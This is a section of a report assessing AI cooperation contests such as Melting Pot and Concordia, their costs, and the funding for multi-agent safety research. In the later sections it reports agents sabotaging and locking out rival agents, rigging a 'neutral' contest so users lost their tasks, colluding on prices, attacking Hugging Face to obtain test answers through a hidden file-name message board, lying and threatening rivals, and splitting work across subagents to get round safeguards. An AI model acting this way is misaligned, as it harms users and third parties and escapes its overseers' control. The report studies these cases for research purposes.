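MindGames and GLEE are related in subject to the earlier contests, but there is little sign that they were successors. Kevin Wang and Jianzhu Yao organised MindGames, and Modal Labs, the Sentient Foundation and Mithril sponsored it. One of its advisers, Yoram Bachrach, co-wrote the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

Wang and colleagues cite the Concordia contest among the earlier live evaluations they build on, along with a tournament for the game Mafia and the TextArena software that runs MindGames. They mistakenly write that Concordia used TrueSkill ratings, and they do not cite Melting Pot. The GLEE organisers mention neither contest in their call for entries.

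The Cooperative AI Foundation does not appear to have run or announced another contest since Concordia. Its list of blog posts up to 9 September 2026 includes doctoral fellowships, summer schools and a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, but no new contest.

The foundation has not publicly explained why. Its account of Concordia describes the difficulty of accepting entrants' code while the software was still changing, but does not give this as a reason to stop. The foundation published Oesterheld's proposal for better tournaments in July 2026, so it is still interested in how to design them.

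## Whether contests made multi-agent safety research less neglected

### What the contests cost

Both contests were cheap by the standards of academic research, going by the published figures. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave MIT $134,175 for Melting Pot, or about $1,150 for each of the 117 registered teams and $5,800 for each of the 23 in the final evaluation. It is unclear whether the $10,000 in prizes came out of this grant. If they were extra, the cost per final team was about $6,300.

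Concordia's known costs are $10,000 in prizes, advertised by CBMM, and $33,000 in computing support, which the Cooperative AI Foundation attributes to Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship. Together they come to $1,720 for each of the 25 final teams. This does not mean that Concordia was cheaper to run, because its figures include nothing for the organisers' work, whereas the grant to MIT probably paid for some of the work on Melting Pot. Neither total appears to include the time of Google DeepMind's researchers, which a grant to MIT would not normally cover.

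The cost of such time can be roughly estimated from another of the foundation's grants, £166,370 (roughly $210,000), which let a new laboratory at the University of Oxford add a postdoctoral researcher between 2021 and 2023. If that money lasted two years, the postdoc cost about $105,000 a year, and the Melting Pot grant would have paid for about 15 months of work. If the nine Melting Pot organisers also each gave an unpaid month, worth $79,000 in total at the same rate, the contest cost more than $9,000 per final team.

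By this reckoning, the grant was worth its cost if two entrants each later did eight months of cooperation research that they would not otherwise have done, and did it as well as the postdoc. Counting the organisers' unpaid months, it would take three such entrants. That is a small number for a contest with more than 600 participants, but the published records do not show whether Melting Pot produced that many.

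Entrants also worked without pay. If each of the 23 final teams put in three person-months (an invented figure), they contributed almost six years of work, worth about $600,000 at the postdoc's rate. That work introduced newcomers to the subject, which was part of the benefit, but it also took established researchers' time away from their own projects, which may have been a loss.

### The foundation's other programmes

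By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants. The Melting Pot grant made up about 4% of their total value of roughly $3.1 million. Some of the others paid for work on problems that the contests had left open. For example, researchers at the University of Michigan are using a $347,424 grant to develop measures of how competently and creatively agents promote others' welfare, which neither contest's score measured.

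New York University received $150,974 to study how agents can adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners, through a later grant that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in 2025. MIT had received a similar amount for a contest on much the same question. The New York researchers planned to test whether their agents could form stable coalitions that raise welfare and whether other players could exploit them.

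Grants like these support a few people for a year or more, and those people already know enough about the subject to write a proposal. Contests reach many more people, but only for a few months. A fair comparison would need to know what both groups did afterwards, and the foundation has published little on this. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, summarised the foundation's work up to the end of 2024, including these results for that year:

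| Programme | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Research grants | £657,000 in new grants |
| PhD fellowships | 16 fellows from 150 applications |
| Summer school | 74% of attendees felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI |
| Retreat for senior researchers | Most participants said it had led to new collaborations |
| Concordia contest | 197 participants and 878 submissions |

Tilli acknowledges that the report concentrates on activities and the reasons for expecting them to work, because most of the foundation's programmes take years to have a measurable effect. The summer school result comes closest to measuring an effect on people, but students who chose to spend a week on a subject and have just enjoyed it are likely to feel motivated. A better test would be to ask them two years later what they were working on. The summary gives only the number of people and submissions for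 Concordia.

The fellowship figures suggest that the field lacked funding as well as interest. The foundation turned down 134 of the 150 applications. If even a third of those came from capable researchers, more fellowships would have added people to the field faster than another contest could. However, money for doctoral students is scarce in most subjects, so some applicants may have cared more about the funding than about cooperation.

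A contest can also lead to a fellowship. It is an easy first step for someone who is not ready to apply for one, and it gives them work to show when they do. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund a research fellowship in Cape Town. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names Akash Kundu as one of the fellows, and the same name appears among the Concordia entrants. Kundu may have moved from the contest to the fellowship, though probably not as a newcomer.

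### Measuring neglect

How neglected an area is depends on its funding relative to its importance. If funding for multi-agent safety research triples while the number of AI agents that interact with one another grows tenfold, the area may well be more neglected than before.

The 2020 citation count by Dafoe and colleagues could serve as a baseline. Repeating it with papers published since 2021 would show whether machine learning researchers now pay less attention to games of pure conflict. An annual count of the people who work on cooperation would be more useful, as long as it separated newcomers from researchers who had only relabelled their work. Attendance at the Cooperative AI Foundation's events is a poor substitute because the organisers decide how many people to admit. The summer school had more than 65 participants in 2025 and 45 in 2026, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative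 AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, but that doesn't mean the field shrank by a third.

Funding is easier to follow and has grown sharply. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, worth up to $10 million and supported by Google.org. That is about 75 times the Melting Pot grant and more than three times the total of the grants the foundation had listed by the end of 2024.

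The call covers four areas: realistic testbeds, the behaviour of large groups of agents, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor deployed agents. Projects last one or two years and receive either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn.

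The area also still seems neglected. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation, as of August 2026, in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. One was a set of basic ability tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Neither Melting Pot nor Concordia had become a standard test for new models, although one of the contests' aims was to build consensus on how to measure cooperation.

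### What AI companies have started to study

AI companies do more multi-agent research than their system cards suggest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with Claude models. In one, three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others.

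Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in which the agents stood down or agreed on some other solution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end.

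In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But the agents with the forum used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation.

These experiments bear on whether the work would get done anyway, which is how the foundation judges neglect. If better models cooperated better, research on cooperation would add little. Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Tewolde likewise cites a 2025 finding that models optimised for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. The truces reached by Mythos 5 are evidence that more capable models do cooperate better,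 although Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

### Contests or deployed agents

If the contests had caused this growth, funders would probably mention them, companies would use their scenarios, and former entrants would lead some of the new projects. If the everyday use of AI agents had caused it, funders and companies would cite products and incidents instead, and interest would also be growing in problems the contests never covered.

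So far, the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of the $10 million fund starts from the fact that agents with different owners are beginning to interact on shared digital infrastructure. The foundation names Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* and its own report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as inspirations for the call. None of them came out of a contest. Anthropic based its translation experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and its study mentions neither contest.

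By August 2025, several companies were selling products that used many agents at once, so they had a commercial reason to study how agents work together, whether or not anyone held a contest. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the examples of Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same problem in parallel, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a task to subagents. OpenAI also had a dedicated multi-agent team.

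Incidents gave funders another reason. Anderson describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group got around Claude's safeguards by dividing its work into harmless-looking tasks for separate subagents. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board made of file names. The November case may have helped persuade funders, but the details of the Hugging Face attack became public too late to explain a funding call announced in June.

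The contests may have influenced the funding call in ways that its stated reasons leave out. Google DeepMind and the foundation had organised two contests together before they became partners in the call, which may have made them more willing to work together again. The call's first area, testbeds, covers the kind of environment that both contests produced, although the examples in the announcement are virtual marketplaces and work that involves several organisations. Once the funders publish the list of recipients, anyone can check it against the lists of entrants. Several matches would suggest that the contests helped prepare people for the work, even if they did not attract the funding.

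The contests also tested how agents deal with strangers, a problem that companies are likely to neglect. Companies want their own agents to work well together because customers pay for that, but they have less reason to protect strangers from those agents or to find out what happens when agents from several companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some problems and intends the fund for the rest. However, neither contest's scores counted what happened to the strangers.

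The deployment of agents therefore better explains the new money and the companies' research. The contests may have prepared some people to use that money, but too few to show up in the available evidence.

### Other AI safety contests

The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, asked entrants for tests instead of agents. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They received more than 80 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They awarded no grand prize because they found no robust problem of major long-term importance.

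*Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents 11 datasets from the contest and proposes four reasons why larger models can do worse on a task. One is that the examples in a prompt can be correct but misleading. In a task called "hindsight neglect", a model had to decide whether someone had been right to take a bet. In the prompt's examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. Larger models were more likely to follow that pattern and judge a bet by its result, which gave the wrong answer when a good bet lost.

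Some of these results soon changed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested larger models on the tasks and found that performance sometimes fell with size and then rose again. GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on hindsight neglect. The reversals were a useful finding, and *Inverse Scaling* credits the contest's tasks with helping to reveal them. Researchers can give the same tasks to each new model, whereas a Concordia scaffold built around the weaknesses of Gemma 2 may be of little use with its successors. In the two cooperation contests, the organisers supplied the reusable tests.

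SafeBench also rewarded tests. Its eight winning entries shared $250,000, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the 2025 Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the results. The average prize of $31,250 could pay for several months of research, but some of the money went to work that was already finished. AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, won $50,000 after its developers at Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich had released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS. The competition had opened in March 2024, so the chance of a prize may have encouraged them, but a project good enough for NeurIPS could well have gone ahead without it.

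Neither example shows how many people a contest brings into a field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) tried to estimate this for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest on finding hidden behaviour in neural networks, and for two events at NeurIPS. The report, written for the Center for AI Safety, measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to better and more relevant research. It tentatively concluded that such programmes compared well with paying for research directly.

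This kind of estimate requires multiplying several uncertain quantities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contest has 60 serious entrants, 5% of them change direction because of it, and each then does two years of research that is half as valuable as an established researcher's. The benefit is 60 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 quality-adjusted years. If only 1% change direction, it is 0.6 years. At the Oxford postdoc's rate, these results would be worth about $315,000 and $63,000, so the Melting Pot grant would look like a bargain at the higher value and a loss at the lower one. The organisers of Melting Pot and Concordia did not collect data on the share of entrants who changed direction.

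### Whether contest work is safety research

Even a contest that recruited many people would not have made safety research less neglected if their work did not make AI systems safer. Melting Pot's organisers wanted "differential" progress, but a sceptic can reply that many of the abilities in these contests can equally be used for harm. In the essay *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff recalls reading a list of the abilities cooperation needs, such as predicting others' behaviour and making credible promises, and thinking it sounded dangerous. The same abilities are useful for deception, manipulation and extortion.

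Commitment, for example, can help agents cooperate, but it can also help them extort each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, if one player can bind itself to cooperate provided the other does, both players' payoffs rise from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that an agent can destroy 8 points' worth of another agent's property by giving up 1 point of its own, and demands 3 points for not doing so. If the agent can't commit, the threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would only lose the agent a point. If it can bind itself to carry out the threat, the victim does better by giving up 3 points than by losing 8.

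| Use of commitment | Gain to the agent that commits | Gain to the other agent | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Threat to destroy property | +3 | −3 | 0 |

A contest that scores agents only on their own returns would give the extortionist three times the cooperator's score. The outcome is even worse if the victim has committed never to pay, because the extortionist then loses 1 point and the victim loses 8. Neither would have lost anything if commitment had been impossible.

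Persuasion, which helped distinguish the best Concordia entries, is just as ambiguous. Even cooperation can harm people outside the group. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices through a public list. A welfare measure that counted only the sellers would rate this as successful cooperation, because the customers who paid the higher prices were not players.

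Peaceful solutions can also be self-serving. In some runs of Anthropic's translation experiment, agents based on Mythos 5 agreed to settle their dispute with a contest comparing how well the program ran in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others accepted the result and gave up their users' tasks. This was better than sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had asked them whether they agreed to the contest.

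The essay defends the field by arguing that AI developers are already building these abilities for other reasons, so researchers in cooperative AI should study them as they emerge and find ways to encourage their beneficial uses. This defence suits the two contests fairly well. Melting Pot's winners wrote rules for four simple games, and Concordia's entrants wrote prompts for a small model that anyone could download. Neither contest seems likely to have given a leading AI company a dangerous ability that it lacked. But the agents were probably also too weak to make other systems safer.

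The better argument for counting the contests as safety research is what they revealed. Melting Pot showed that a plausible score could reward agents for eliminating strangers. Smith and colleagues found evidence in the Concordia contest that language-model agents struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Both findings could help people decide whether to trust agents in a shared environment. The findings came mainly from the organisers' analysis, which required many independent entries.

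Entrants' own work is harder to classify. A team that raised its agents' returns without checking how their partners fared was doing ordinary engineering, even if its agents happened to cooperate. Other teams may have studied why their agents broke promises or how the agents could resist exploitation, which is closer to safety research. Even training agents to resist exploitation can have side effects. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents and to run a business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

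The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the possibility of differential progress as an open question. Its March 2022 seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, included a talk on how to measure such progress, more than a year before the Melting Pot contest. In its guidance for grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation still asks for research on how far developers can advance beneficial cooperative abilities separately from harmful ones. It prefers measures that distinguish good uses of an ability from bad ones, which neither contest's main score did.

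The guidance also distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). An agent that could carry out a threat but never makes one has the capability for extortion without the propensity. Focusing on propensities does not remove the ambiguity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one setting and cause conflict in another. Punishing free riders in *Clean Up* may get the river cleaned, but punishing every accidental slight may start a feud.

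Research that the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded since the contests may produce better measures. The foundation says that in 2025 it gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways to measure the abilities AI systems need for coercion, some of which also make promises credible. A future contest could test both uses of the same ability. For each scenario in which a binding promise makes a deal possible, the organisers could add one in which a binding threat would benefit the agent making it, without telling agents which kind they were in. They could then score each agent on how much its partners gained or lost compared with not dealing with it. An agent that had only become better at commitment would gain points in the first kind of scenario and lose them in the second.
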